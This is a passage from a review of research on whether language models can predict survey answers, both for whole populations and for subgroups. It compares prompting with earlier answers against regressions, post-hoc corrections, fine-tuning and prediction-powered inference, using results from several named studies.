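| Claude Opus 5.5 | 27 | 25 | 29 | 38 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 15 | 16 | 15 | 19 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 13 | 14 | 16 | 18 |

Fable's rise from 30 to 54 means its typical error on an evenly split question fell from about 9.1 points to 6.8. This is a useful gain, but the prediction is still only as accurate as a very small poll. The split in the table also happened to give both models their best results. Over five random splits of all 246 questions, Fable averaged 50.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol 41.0.

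Answers from other polls barely helped, so the gain did not come mainly from bringing the models up to date with the news. The pollster's habits, such as how readily it offers "not sure" as an option, can't explain much of the gain either. The prompt and the target share those habits when they come from the same survey, but the previous week's report came from the same pollster and added little.

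The study also partly shows how accuracy changes with the number of answers provided, which earlier work on group examples does not. With no answers, Fable's predictions were worth 31.2 respondents. Three randomly chosen answers raised this to 38.5, ten to 45.3, and half the survey to 50.5, so the first three produced more than a third of the total gain. Choosing ten questions to cover the survey's topics, rather than at random, reduced the squared error on the remaining questions by 10% to 24% for five of the six models tested.

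The gain also appeared outside this poll. On 179 questions from eight other pollsters, Fable rose from 58 to 79 and GPT-6.1 Sol from 35 to 54. On 815 older questions, both gained only about a fifth. Bang and colleagues had held back the next two weekly reports until they finalized their method. On the 126 questions in those reports, showing the models the group's earlier answers multiplied the worth of the 11 closed models by 1.5 to 2.5. On the 53 of these questions that had not appeared in the earlier reports, the increase was smaller, by a factor of 1.0 to 1.7.

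### How much came from near-duplicates

Polls often ask a battery of similar questions, such as whether people have a favourable view of each of several politicians. For 61 of the 246 questions, the prompt happened to include another item from the same battery. Fable's worth rose from 23 to 125 on these questions, and GPT-6 Astra's rose from 17 to 89. If all the questions are about equally hard to estimate from a random sample, these 61 account for roughly three fifths of the fall in Fable's squared error across the full set.

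On the other 185 questions, the four models that gained most were still worth 28% to 41% more with the group's earlier answers than without them. The other nine gained 2% to 19%.

A stricter check excluded every question that had the same answer options as any question in the prompt, which left 107:

| Model | No answers | Other pollsters | Previous week | Same survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 29 | 34 | 34 | 40 |
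| GPT-6 Astra | 26 | 22 | 28 | 43 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25 | 30 | 31 | 40 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 24 | 23 | 29 | 27 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 14 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 11 | 13 | 16 | 14 |

Three models still gained a good deal from the same survey's answers, so they did more than copy percentages from one item to the next. For Fable, however, answers from other polls produced about half of this smaller gain. Opus and Haiku did slightly better with the previous week's answers than with the same survey's, and Luna did not benefit at all. Models seem to differ greatly in their ability to learn from loosely related answers, which may be one reason group examples helped most models so little on American politics in Meister and colleagues' benchmark.

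The most useful near-duplicate is the same question from a recent poll. For 44 questions that the pollster repeated after a median of 12 days, reusing the old percentages was as accurate as polling 286 respondents. When Fable had the old percentages in its prompt and could adjust them, its predictions were as accurate as polling 390. Any gain from the other models tested was too small to distinguish from chance.

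### Predicting subgroups from the overall result

For subgroups, Bang and colleagues gave the models the whole population's actual answer to the target question, rather than the group's answers to other questions. The models then had to predict how 20 groups had answered it, including men, women, age groups, party supporters and people who voted for each candidate in 2024. This method can break a known result down by group, but it can't predict the result of a question that hasn't been asked yet.

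Using the overall result as the prediction for every group was as accurate as polling 15 members of the group. The 11 closed models were as accurate as polling between 6 and 27 members when given only the group's label, and between 26 and 163 when the prompt also included the overall result. Fable rose from 27 members to 163, which reduces the typical error on an evenly split question from 9.6 percentage points to 3.9.

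Most of this gain comes from a simple arithmetic correction. Suppose a model predicts 58% support among everyone and 70% among Democrats, but the real overall figure is 50%. The model was 8 points too high overall and was probably too high for Democrats as well. Adding its predicted gap of 12 points to the real overall figure gives a better estimate for Democrats, 62%. With this correction alone, Fable was worth 116.

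The correction works because a model tends to make similar errors on related predictions. If *G* is the average squared error of each of two predictions and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, subtracting one error from the other leaves a squared error of 2(1 − *ρ*)*G*. Worth is therefore multiplied by

1 / (2(1 − *ρ*))

This is 2.5 at a correlation of 0.8. If the correlation is below 0.5, the correction makes the prediction worse. The actual correlations between a subgroup's errors and the errors for everyone ranged from 0.68 to 0.89.

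Averaging the predictions of two different models multiplies worth by only 2 / (1 + *ρ*), which is 1.11 at the same correlation. Combining models helped little in practice because models from different companies made many of the same errors. Combining Fable with all 12 other models raised its worth on the weekly poll from 31.2 to 32.7, much less than three real answers did.

Even the best subgroup estimates were less accurate than the poll's own subgroup samples. The poll interviews roughly 170 Black and 200 Hispanic people each week, while Fable's predictions for these groups were as accurate as samples of 103 and 118 respondents. For men and women, whose views are usually close to the average, the overall result alone was as accurate as a sample of 179, more than five times the equivalent sample size for the best label-only prediction.

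### Correcting the prediction afterwards

A researcher could also leave the real answers out of the prompt and use them afterwards to correct the model's prediction. Bang and colleagues compared their prompts with corrections of this kind. They tried six simple formulas for all respondents, such as shifting a prediction by the model's average error on questions with the same options, and three for subgroups, including the one in the example about Democrats. They also trained gradient-boosted trees, a standard method that combines many small decision rules, to predict the model's error from about 200 other questions.

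| Model and target | Label alone | Best formula | Trained correction | Answers in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, all respondents | 31 | 38 | 34 | 54 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, all respondents | 24 | 32 | 27 | 47 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, all respondents | 13 | 14 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, subgroups | 27 | 137 | 149 | 163 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, subgroups | 17 | 95 | 111 | 130 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, subgroups | 11 | 44 | 50 | 51 |

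For respondents as a whole, the strong models made much better use of the earlier answers than the correction formulas did, even though the researchers gave the formulas an advantage by choosing the best one after seeing the results. For subgroups, the trained correction did almost as well as prompting the models, but it also drew on real group results that the models were not given.

The corrections also depended on the model's predictions. Trees trained only on the question text and the real survey data were worth 9 respondents for the population and 22 for a group. The model's predictions therefore added information that the earlier answers did not contain.

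A researcher who can still interview people should usually ask them the target question. Asking 100 people the other half of the questionnaire made Fable's predictions worth 19 more respondents, while asking them the target question adds 100. With a budget of 50 interviews per question, asking every question and averaging the results with Fable's predictions was worth 81 respondents, compared with 72 for asking 100 people half of the questions and predicting the rest.

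### Baltimore residents and questions not yet asked

Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, tested response histories on an annual survey of Baltimore City and the surrounding county. For each of the 1,271 people who took part in 2025, they gave GPT-4.1 the person's profile and answers, 258 in all, and had it answer 22 questions from the 2026 questionnaire as that person. They registered the predictions and their planned tests on 8 July 2026, before fieldwork began, and later compared the predictions with the answers of 1,161 residents.

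They wanted to know whether simulations could help choose survey questions, so they mainly tested whether the model ranked the questions correctly. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. The last column compares two random halves of the real respondents, to show how much rankings differ by chance alone.

| What the questions were ranked by | Model and residents | Two halves of the residents |
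|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| Variance of answers | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| Gap between city and county | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Gap between Black and White residents | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Gap between full-time workers and the unemployed | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Gap between conservatives and liberals | 0.08 | 0.35 |

The model ranked the average answers fairly well, and half of its predicted averages were within 0.06 of the real ones on a scale from 0 to 1. But with only 22 questions, the true correlation could plausibly lie between 0.34 and 0.90. The employment result is also uncertain because it meets the registered threshold only after a later correction. A coding error had discarded some valid simulated answers, and without the correction the correlation is 0.43. The failure on ideology is weaker evidence against the model than it seems, since conservatives and liberals barely differed on these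 mostly local questions.

The researchers used two baselines to test whether the 2025 answers could have produced the same ranking without a model. One predicted each new question's average from the 2025 question with the most similar wording, and the other used all 2025 questions in the same part of the survey. Their correlations with the real averages were only 0.22 and 0.19, though the wording baseline did better than the model on variance, at 0.43. Both baselines are crude. For instance, the wording baseline matched questions about how often people walk or cycle with one about attending religious services.

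The study had no version with demographics alone, so it shows that a model with a full history can anticipate new questions, but not how much of that ability came from the history.

Fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples of the task, made little difference. Bafna and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to make two versions of GPT-4.1, each trained on 85 residents' answers from an earlier year. The correlations for average answers were 0.69 and 0.64, no better than before. The ranking by variance improved to 0.44 and 0.43, because the fine-tuned models' answers were more varied.

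### Copied answers and unfamiliar neighbourhoods

The questionnaire also contained six questions about transport problems that residents had already answered in 2025. Every simulated resident with a valid 2025 answer repeated it exactly. This predicted the average answers well because the real averages hardly changed. Including these near-duplicate questions would have inflated the correlation for average answers from 0.71 to 0.86.

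The main set mistakenly included one repeated question, which asked whether any windows had been open in the past 24 hours. The model repeated the 2025 answers and predicted 64%, but the actual 2026 figure was 37.5%. Memory of old results could in principle have helped on the ten of the 22 questions that had also appeared in the 2024 survey, but the correlation for average answers was higher, at 0.80, on the 12 that had never appeared in the same form.

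The simulated residents' answers were too similar. The model predicted that 85% of residents walked a few times a week, compared with 16% in the survey, and every simulated resident said they never cycled. In a statistical test, the simulated and real distributions differed on 20 of the 22 questions.

The clearest failure was on a separate set of questions about 11 neighbourhoods. The model predicted that 4% of residents would know nothing about a neighbourhood called Homeland, but 56% of real residents said they knew nothing about it. It did rank the neighbourhoods well by how many people would seriously consider living in them. A model's training text can contain a lot of information about a neighbourhood's reputation without showing how few people have heard of it.

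### National topics and local knowledge

Bang and colleagues gave each model one list of percentages for the whole population, which can correct the model's estimate of how opinion is divided. In the Baltimore study, Bafna and colleagues gave a model 1,271 separate histories and combined the results. This allows comparisons between any groups in the sample, but the combined answers varied too little. The Baltimore study also used a model from April 2025, while Bang and colleagues used much stronger ones. Neither study shows whether the predictions were right for individuals, because Bang and colleagues predicted only percentages, and Bafna and colleagues compared simulations of the 2025 participants with a new sample of residents.

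The tests also differed in subject. Weekly national polls repeatedly ask about the same politicians and disputes, so a model starts with a fair amount of relevant information, and other questions in the poll are often closely related to the one being predicted. The Baltimore survey covered topics on which no one publishes weekly figures, such as how many neighbours people know by name. The model's largest errors in that survey were on questions about residents' own streets, the local housing market and plans to move.

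Morris, Leff and Enns report a similar contrast between familiar and unfamiliar subjects in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* One system of digital twins came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump, but missed by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. This work comes from Verasight, a company that sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in the outcome. In December 2025, Verasight asked other researchers to submit questions, put them to 2,000 US adults and had a model predict the answers from demographic traits alone. *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* concludes that the simulated answers failed to reproduce the human ones on both political and non-political questions.

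Digital twins also estimated public opinion poorly in a Pew Research Center test, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults (Smith and colleagues, 2026, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*). In a companion chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), Smith and colleagues report that the twins exaggerated differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

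The Baltimore predictions also exaggerated group differences. Averaged over 21 questions, the predicted gap between full-time workers and unemployed residents was 0.72 standard deviations, and the real gap was 0.32. Part of the exaggeration comes from the measure, since the same gap is larger in standard deviations when the answers vary less. But on trust in Johns Hopkins University, the model predicted a gap of 0.80, and the real gap was 0.02.

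Elections let researchers check predictions against actual results instead of another survey. In 14 Senate races in November 2026, simulated survey data missed the margin between the two parties by 8.3 points (root mean square error), according to Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*. Averages of real polls from the same day missed the margin by 6.4 points.

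## Other ways to use the same answers

Instead of putting real survey answers in a prompt, researchers could train a conventional statistical model on them, use them to correct a language model's predictions, or spend the money on more interviews. In Bang and colleagues' weekly polls, the strongest models gained more from having the answers in the prompt than from simple corrections afterwards. Most other comparisons favour the alternatives, but the alternatives often used more information.

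The extra material that other methods use is usually other people's answers to the target question, which a regression needs for training. A language model prompted with a group's earlier answers can also predict answers to a question that nobody has answered yet.

### Learning from other people's answers

The simplest alternative to a language model is a lookup table, which predicts the most common answer among real people with the same traits. *When Synthetic Users Fail* compared four language models given demographic prompts, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a lookup table, a logistic regression and a random forest. On ten questions from the General Social Survey, the language models at best tied with the lookup table at predicting individuals, and the most accurate trained method beat them. On the World Values Survey, they were 11 to 22 points less accurate than the baseline. In *Silicon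 Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026), a statistical model fitted to 100 respondents scored better than all six language models.

Those prompts contained only traits, so adding earlier answers might have narrowed the gap. *Graph-Based Alternatives to LLMs for Human Simulation* (Suh, Moon and Chang, 2025) tested this on OpinionQA and on Twin-2K-500, the dataset used for the digital twins. The table shows exact-match accuracy for Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

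| Method | OpinionQA | Twin-2K-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 27.9% | 35.1% |
| Traits in the prompt | 39.4% | 52.1% |
| Traits and 8 of the person's own answers in the prompt | 43.7% | 56.1% |
| Fine-tuned on other people's answers, traits in the prompt | 48.8% | 61.5% |

Adding eight of a person's own answers to the prompt raised accuracy by about four points. Fine-tuning the model on other people's answers raised it by more than nine points, even with none of the person's own answers in the prompt. The fine-tuned model had learned from thousands of people which answers to these questions were common. Using both the person's own answers and other people's worked better still, and brought another small model, Llama 2, to 56% accuracy on OpinionQA.

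Suh and colleagues then built a predictor that needs no language model for questions people have already answered. It represents a survey as a network that links each person to the answers they chose and the demographic groups they belong to. During training, the researchers hide some links and adjust the network until it predicts them well. People with similar answers end up with similar representations, so one person's choices help predict another's. The network matched or beat the best language-model method on all three datasets in the study, with about a thousandth of the parameters.

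A new question has no links in the network yet, so the researchers estimated its place from an open language model's embedding of its text. This was again about as accurate as the best language-model methods. So even for a new question, prompting isn't necessarily the better choice if the researcher has a large archive of answers to other questions to train on. Most of the language models in this comparison were small, but Suh and colleagues report that adding leading closed models did not change their main conclusions.

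Another option is to train the language model on a large collection of surveys. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) did this in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* and reduced the gap between predicted and real group answers by up to 46%.

### An early attempt to learn a representation of each person

*The steerability of large language models toward data-driven personas* (Li, Peris and colleagues, 2023) combined patterns across respondents with a language model. The study is dated because its models had 1.3 to 7 billion parameters and were poor at using anything in a prompt, but its results still help explain why methods trained on other people's answers do so well.

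The researchers converted each OpinionQA answer to a number from 0 to 1, and gave every person and every question a list of 16 numbers. They adjusted the lists until multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results came close to the person's known answers:

predicted answer = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + p₁₆q₁₆

Li and colleagues used collaborative filtering, the technique recommender systems use to predict which films a customer will like, to turn each person's survey answers into 16 numbers. They then trained a small network to turn those numbers into extra input for each layer of the language model. This requires access to the model's internal layers, so it doesn't work with a closed model.

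With GPT-J, the largest of the older models in the study, accuracy was 31.9% with the person's demographics in the prompt and 39.3% with five related answers. With the learned representation, it was 61.8%. Changing the number of answers in the prompt made little difference:

| Related answers in the prompt | GPT-J accuracy |
|---|---|
| 3 | 37.9% |
| 5 | 39.3% |
| 8 | 38.3% |
| 10 | 38.5% |

Most of the jump to 61.8% probably came from the model learning how people in general answer these questions, rather than from personal information. When Li and colleagues replaced each person's representation with the average for everyone at the same level of education, GPT-J still scored 53.7%, even though education is a weak guide to most opinions. The average for a person's political party gave 55.6%, which leaves about six points for information specific to the individual.

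Accuracy for people outside the training data rose from 41.4% with one known answer to 49.3% with five, 55.1% with 20 and 58.8% with 100. With only a few known answers, the party average would probably have been a better guess. Zhao and colleagues' trained network uses the same idea, predicting a group's answers from patterns across other groups.

### Correcting the percentages a model states

A correction adjusts the language model's output without changing the model, so it works with any closed model. Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, used questions for which they knew both the model's predicted share and the real share for each answer option. They fitted a regression that predicts the real share from the model's share, treating each option as a separate data point. For a new question, they applied the regression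 to every option and rescaled the results to add up to 100%.

Suppose the regression finds this line (invented here):

corrected share = 0.10 + 0.6 × predicted share

The line turns a prediction of 80% Yes and 20% No into 58% and 22%, which becomes 72.5% and 27.5% when rescaled to add up to 100%. This reduces an exaggerated majority, but the line makes the same change to every 80/20 prediction, whatever the question. It also can't put No ahead of Yes when the model wrongly predicts a Yes majority, which relevant answers in a prompt can in principle do.

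Kambhatla and colleagues tested 15 models on OpinionQA, the World Values Survey and the Wellcome Global Monitor, an international survey about science and health. The correction raised the alignment score by an average of 16.3 points, on a scale from 0 to 100, across all models, prompts and ways of reading the predictions. But two of the three ways of reading predictions built each distribution from only five single answers, which gives very rough percentages. For the five main models, the correction raised the score by about 20 points for those distributions and only about 5 for percentages that the models stated directly.

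Some of the corrected predictions may just be equal shares for every answer option. On the World Values Survey, nine of the 15 corrected scores for the main models without a group label are exactly 80.3, across four different models. The most likely explanation is that the regression ignored the model's shares and gave every option the same share, which one of the regression types the researchers tried can do. A baseline of equal shares would have confirmed this or ruled it out, but the main comparison doesn't include one.

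The researchers also gave the same five known distributions to the regression, and to the models as examples in the prompt. The table shows alignment for stated percentages, averaged over the five main models.

| Survey and prompt | No examples | Five in the prompt | Correction from the same five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellcome, no group label | 82.3 | 86.3 | 87.8 |
| Wellcome, with label | 84.0 | 79.1 | 87.4 |
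| OpinionQA, no group label | 83.5 | 88.0 | 86.3 |
| OpinionQA, with label | 83.4 | 80.1 | 88.3 |
| World Values Survey, no group label | 74.6 | 81.1 | 83.0 |
| World Values Survey, with label | 75.9 | 79.1 | 83.1 |

The correction did better in five of the six comparisons, and fitting it to five distributions worked nearly as well as fitting it to the full training data. However, the test was much harder on prompting than Meister and colleagues' benchmark, where the examples showed the same group's answers to similar questions. Here the researchers drew the examples at random from all groups and questions. How Republicans answered one question is little help in predicting how young adults will answer another, and such examples may well mislead a model that has to predict a named group's answers. The result shows that a correction can use almost any known distributions, including ones that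 aren't relevant enough to use in a prompt.

The correction also made predictions worse for some groups. It used the same regression for every group, so it helped most where the models had been least accurate and hurt where they had been nearly right. Without group labels in the prompt, average alignment rose from 69.7 to 81.1 for Central Africa and from 73.3 to 83.9 for South America, but fell from 85.6 to 82.6 for Australia and New Zealand and from 86.2 to 84.1 for Northern Europe. For Llama 3.2 90B, alignment for Northern Europe fell by almost ten points. Few of these differences are statistically reliable, since each group had only four to six test questions. Kambhatla and colleagues suggest that a separate correction for each group might do better, but they did not test one.

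### Correcting with a hundred interviews

If researchers can ask some people the target question, they can measure the model's error on that question directly. Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, used a method known as prediction-powered inference, or rectification. A model predicts an answer for each person in a large population file, and a small random sample of people answer for themselves:

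estimate = λ × average prediction for people not interviewed + average of (real answer − λ × prediction) for people interviewed

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much the estimate relies on the model. Suppose a model predicts 70% support for a policy among people not interviewed and 72% among those interviewed, but 60% of those interviewed actually support it. The estimate is 70 + (60 − 72), or 58%, when λ is 1, and the 60% from the interviews when λ is 0. The method chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible.

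Krsteski and colleagues tried this with 100 interviews, estimating three averages: daily calorie intake, people's standard of living compared with their parents', and a rating of how well Supreme Court justices keep politics out of their decisions. The table shows the average error as a percentage of the true value.

| Source of the predictions | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Simple baseline | 24% | – |
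| Demographics | 56% | 4.3% |
| Demographics and a summary of earlier answers | 51% | 5.4% |
| Fine-tuning on earlier rounds of the survey | 35% | 2.8% |

The simple baseline used random answers for the two opinion questions and each person's report from another day for calories. Its calorie estimate differed from the true average by 8%, compared with 82% for simulated people based on a summary of the same reports. When an archive contains the target question, reusing the old answers can be far more accurate than asking a language model to interpret them.

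The low errors after correction come more from the interviews than from the models. The average λ was 0.15 for calories, 0.3 for living standards and 0.05 for the Supreme Court, so the method gave the predictions little weight. Predictions based on summaries of earlier answers made the 100 interviews as precise as about 114 interviews on calories, 106 on living standards and 101 on the Court. With demographics alone, the figures were 106, 105 and 103. Earlier answers therefore improved precision somewhat on calories and hardly at all on the opinion questions.

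A correction for the whole population can make predictions worse for a subgroup, as with Kambhatla and colleagues' regression. Correcting the fine-tuned model's calorie predictions this way cut the error for men from 13.9% to 8.7% but raised it for women from 4.6% to 7.3%.

The correction works with closed models such as GPT-4o mini, one of the four models in the study. A closed model can be fine-tuned only if the company offers that as a service. Answers used for fine-tuning also can't be reused for correction, because a model's errors on its own training examples are misleadingly small. Krsteski and colleagues therefore divided 1,000 answers about diet between the two uses. The error in average calories was lowest, at about 1.2%, when no more than a fifth of the answers went to fine-tuning. It was 1.9% with two fifths and 3.0% with three fifths or more. Fine-tuning on more answers made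 the predictions more useful, but the gain in precision never got much above 1%. The researchers recommend keeping most of the answers for correction. With gains this small, a plain average of all 1,000 answers is a reasonable alternative, and it doesn't need a model.

### Three measures from a South Korean pilot

Surveys often begin with a small pilot. In *Beyond the Mean*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the full survey a model could reconstruct from one. They used a May 2020 survey in which 1,466 South Koreans rated the accuracy of 36 true and false claims about COVID-19. The researchers treated 74 of the respondents as the pilot and predicted the ratings of the other 1,392. Every prompt contained the person's demographics and their answers to questions about attitudes, emotions and news sources.

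They scored each person's ability to tell true claims from false ones. The first column of figures below shows how closely the relationships between this ability and people's traits and attitudes matched those among real people (1 is perfect). The second shows how far the distribution of predicted scores was from the real one (0 is perfect). The third shows the correlation between individuals' real and predicted scores.

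| Method | Relations | Distribution | Individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims in one prompt | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| One claim per prompt | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| All claims, with five pilot respondents as examples | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| One claim, with five pilot respondents as examples | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Fine-tuning, answers as text | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.17 |
| Fine-tuning, answers from an added classifier | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.37 |

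Light fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B did best on all three measures, but only with a small added component that chooses among the answer options. Without it, fine-tuning was no better than some of the prompts. Fine-tuning also requires access to the model's weights. For users of closed models, the easiest improvement was to ask about one claim at a time, which raised the individual correlation from 0.12 to 0.31 with no pilot data. The best fine-tuned model was clearly better than this prompt only on the distribution, since their margins of error overlap on relations and individuals.

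Adding pilot respondents' complete sets of ratings as examples improved the distribution but weakened the other two results when each prompt contained one claim. Because these ratings came from other people, the experiment doesn't test what a person's own earlier answers contribute.

Rectification produces only averages, so Choi and colleagues could not score it on all three measures. It helped when a prompt's estimate was far off, but it made a nearly perfect estimate worse. The real average rating of false claims was 2.04 on a four-point scale, and the correction moved one estimate from 1.77 to 2.12 and another from 2.02 to 2.11. All the corrected estimates were within 0.01 of each other and presumably close to the pilot's own average, so a pilot whose average is off by chance can make a good prediction worse.

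Even the best method did poorly on conservatives, for whom the score on relations fell from 0.85 to 0.40 and the individual correlation from 0.37 to 0.17. Both figures are imprecise because the sample had only 215 conservatives. The study also lacks an ordinary regression fitted to the same 74 people, which would have shown whether the language model was worth using.

### Making an existing survey more precise

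Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, compared predictions from language models with those from conventional statistical models trained on answers to the same questions, either from earlier years or from other respondents in the same year. They applied the same kind of correction to 83 questions from two large US surveys, the General Social Survey and the National Health Interview Survey, using census records of more than three million people as the population file.

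| Predictions from | Gain in effective sample size, opinion survey | Gain, health survey |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical model, earlier years | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| Statistical model, same year | 6.5% | 9.8% |
| Best language model | 2.8% | 2.6% |

The language models' one advantage was that they could start without training data. On self-rated health, GPT-5-mini's predictions had a correlation of 0.44 with the real answers. A statistical model reached only 0.33 after training on 100 people, but 0.46 with 1,000 and 0.49 with 5,000, so it needed roughly 1,000 people's answers to match GPT-5-mini.

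Some of Wei and Zhu's prompts were "few-shot". For the opinion survey, this meant that the prompt showed 20 people from earlier years, each with a demographic profile and an answer to the target question. Other papers use the term for prompts with a person's own earlier answers. This prompt contained none of the simulated person's earlier answers, so the results don't measure the value of a response history.

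Wei and Zhu do give a formula that can put a rough price on one. If predictions have a correlation of *r* with the real answers, are on the right scale and cover a very large population, then *n* interviews are as precise as

*n* / (1 − *r*²)

In Kinzinger and Hartmann's German panel, the average correlation was 0.29 with demographics and 0.51 with 728 earlier answers. By this formula, 100 interviews would be worth about 109 with the predictions based on demographics and 135 with those based on earlier answers. In Peng and colleagues' new studies, where the earlier answers were mostly about other subjects, the correlations were 0.145 and 0.197, so 100 interviews would be worth only about 102 and 104. A panel company that already holds relevant histories for thousands of members could save many interviews, but it should check whether a regression on the same histories would save more.

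### Choosing a method

Prompting with earlier answers makes most sense for a new question, or a new wording of an old one, when the researcher has a few closely related answers and no way to train a model. In that situation there is no data to fit a regression to. Once several hundred people have answered the target question, or an earlier survey has asked it in the same form, a regression is easy to fit and the researcher should try it before a language model. If the same question was asked recently, the old result is the first baseline to improve on.

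A correction fitted to other questions is useful when a model's percentages are consistently too extreme or too even. It won't fix a prediction that gives the wrong answer the highest percentage. Researchers can apply the correction after any prompt, including one with group examples, but they should check it separately for each group they care about.

If people are still available to interview, asking them the target question is usually the better choice, as it was in the weekly polls.

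## Audits of how models use the answers they are shown

A model may predict well from earlier answers by inferring something about the people who gave them, or by repeating the answer to the most similar question. Both methods can produce the same accuracy score. The difference matters when a researcher's archive contains nothing close to the new question, because the model then has no useful answer to copy.

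### Predicting views on guns from views on climate

Ma and Powell, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?* (2025), tested the two explanations by varying how similar the earlier answers were to the target. They turned 64 OpinionQA questions on a wide range of subjects into statements, and 376 American adults rated their agreement with each on a five-point scale. Some views on quite different subjects were correlated. For example, people who wanted the government to prioritise climate change also tended to think that more guns are bad for society (correlation 0.58).

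The researchers first tested whether GPT-4o could predict how people's answers to different statements correlate. They gave it one statement with one of the five possible answers and asked how the same person would answer another statement. They repeated this for all five answers to estimate the correlation for each pair, then compared the estimate with the real correlation. Across all 2,016 pairs, the estimated and real correlations correlated at 0.80. The figure was still 0.77 for pairs of statements with little similarity in meaning, which copying can't explain.

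However, GPT-4o's estimated correlations were much too strong. Most were close to −1 or 1, while the real ones ranged from −0.65 to 0.76. This is partly because the model gave one best guess for each possible answer, whereas real people who give the same answer to one statement disagree on another. Suppose its guesses for the second statement are 3, 3, 3, 4 and 4 as the answer to the first rises from 1 to 5. The correlation is 0.87, even though the guesses rise by only one point.

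Ma and Powell then had GPT-4o predict the real participants' answers. Some prompts contained the person's answers to the statements closest in meaning to the target, while others contained answers to the dissimilar statements that correlated most strongly with the target in the survey. Random forests trained on the same answers show roughly how much information each set contained.

| Answers in the prompt | GPT-4o | Random forest |
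|---|---|---|
| 3 similar | 43.5% | 47.7% |
| 8 similar | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| 3 dissimilar | 40.4% | 44.4% |
| 8 dissimilar | 41.9% | 45.5% |

Answers on other subjects raised GPT-4o's accuracy well above the 29.4% expected by chance. Similar answers added about three more percentage points, but they helped the random forests at least as much. Similar answers therefore seem to help mostly because they contain more information, not because a model can copy them.

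For 24 of the 64 statements, the random forests predicted better from three dissimilar answers than from three similar ones. On these statements, a model that only matched wording should do worse with the dissimilar answers. GPT-4o did slightly better with them, at 42.0% against 41.2%, but the random forests gained 3.4 points. Ma and Powell conclude that GPT-4o makes real inferences about people and also relies on surface similarity, which seems a fair reading of such a small gain.

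The dissimilar answers were also the best available, because the researchers chose them using people's answers to the target question. With a new question, nobody knows which answers on other subjects correlate with it. A model that relies on surface similarity may then give too much weight to an answer that only sounds relevant, which is a problem for every use, from estimating one percentage to simulating individuals.

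### What assistant training does to predictions from examples

Training a pretrained model, which only continues text, to be an assistant makes it worse at sampling from a distribution. *Spectrum Tuning* examines whether this training also reduces "in-context steerability", the paper's term for a model's ability to adjust to examples. If a model is shown three translations before a fourth sentence, the examples only indicate the task, because the model can already translate between the two languages. When a model has to predict one person's opinions, the examples contain information that it can't already have.

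To measure the ability, the researchers gave the model a prompt with a task description followed by one person's answers in sequence. At each step they recorded the probability that the model assigned to the person's actual next answer. They scored the model with logarithmic loss, which is low when that probability is high and which also underlies Sorensen and colleagues' measure of usable information. They also recorded how often the model's top choice was right. They compared the pretrained and assistant versions of three open models, and tried several prompt formats to get the best performance from the assistant versions.

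On tasks with a fixed set of answers, the assistant version was significantly less accurate in 35 of 76 comparisons and significantly more accurate in seven. On ordinary capability tests with examples in the prompt, it was better in eight of 24 comparisons and worse in two. The loss of accuracy was therefore specific to tasks where the model has to adjust to a particular person or distribution.

The next table shows the results for individuals in the World Values Survey, averaged over prompts with 1 to 21 of the person's earlier answers. The figure in brackets is the average loss converted back into a typical probability for the real answer.

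| Model | Pretrained | Assistant | After Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 42.1% (22%) | 40.4% (2%) | 42.6% (26%) |
| Qwen3 14B | 41.1% (18%) | 40.6% (1%) | 44.3% (23%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.6% (21%) | 39.4% (17%) | 41.7% (24%) |

Assistant training lowered accuracy by at most 2.2 points, but it badly distorted the probabilities of two models, Gemma and Qwen. They assigned almost all the probability to one option, so the real answer got almost none when that option was wrong. This mainly harms researchers who use token probabilities to estimate the percentage of people who give each answer. It matters much less to researchers who only need a best guess for each person.

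These scores don't isolate how much a model learns from each example. An overconfident model can have a high loss even if the examples help it as much as they help its pretrained version. The evidence that assistants predict people worse is therefore stronger than the evidence that they make less use of the examples. The researchers did not establish the cause, but they suggest that assistant training creates strong expectations that a few examples can't override.

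The proposed remedy, Spectrum Tuning, replaces the usual assistant training. It trains the pretrained model on more than 90 tasks, many of them made up of individual people's answers. Each training text contains a description followed by examples in random order, and only the answers count towards the loss. Before the first answer, the model sees only the description, so it does best by matching its probabilities to the distribution of people's answers. For later answers, it does best by adjusting to the person. On tasks with fixed answer options from data sources not used in training, the tuned model had a lower loss than the pretrained model in 14 of 15 comparisons. Accuracy improved significantly in three and fell in two.

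Users of a closed model can't apply this method without the pretrained weights, and a company's fine-tuning service can't replace them if it starts from a model already trained as an assistant.

### Profiles that determine too much

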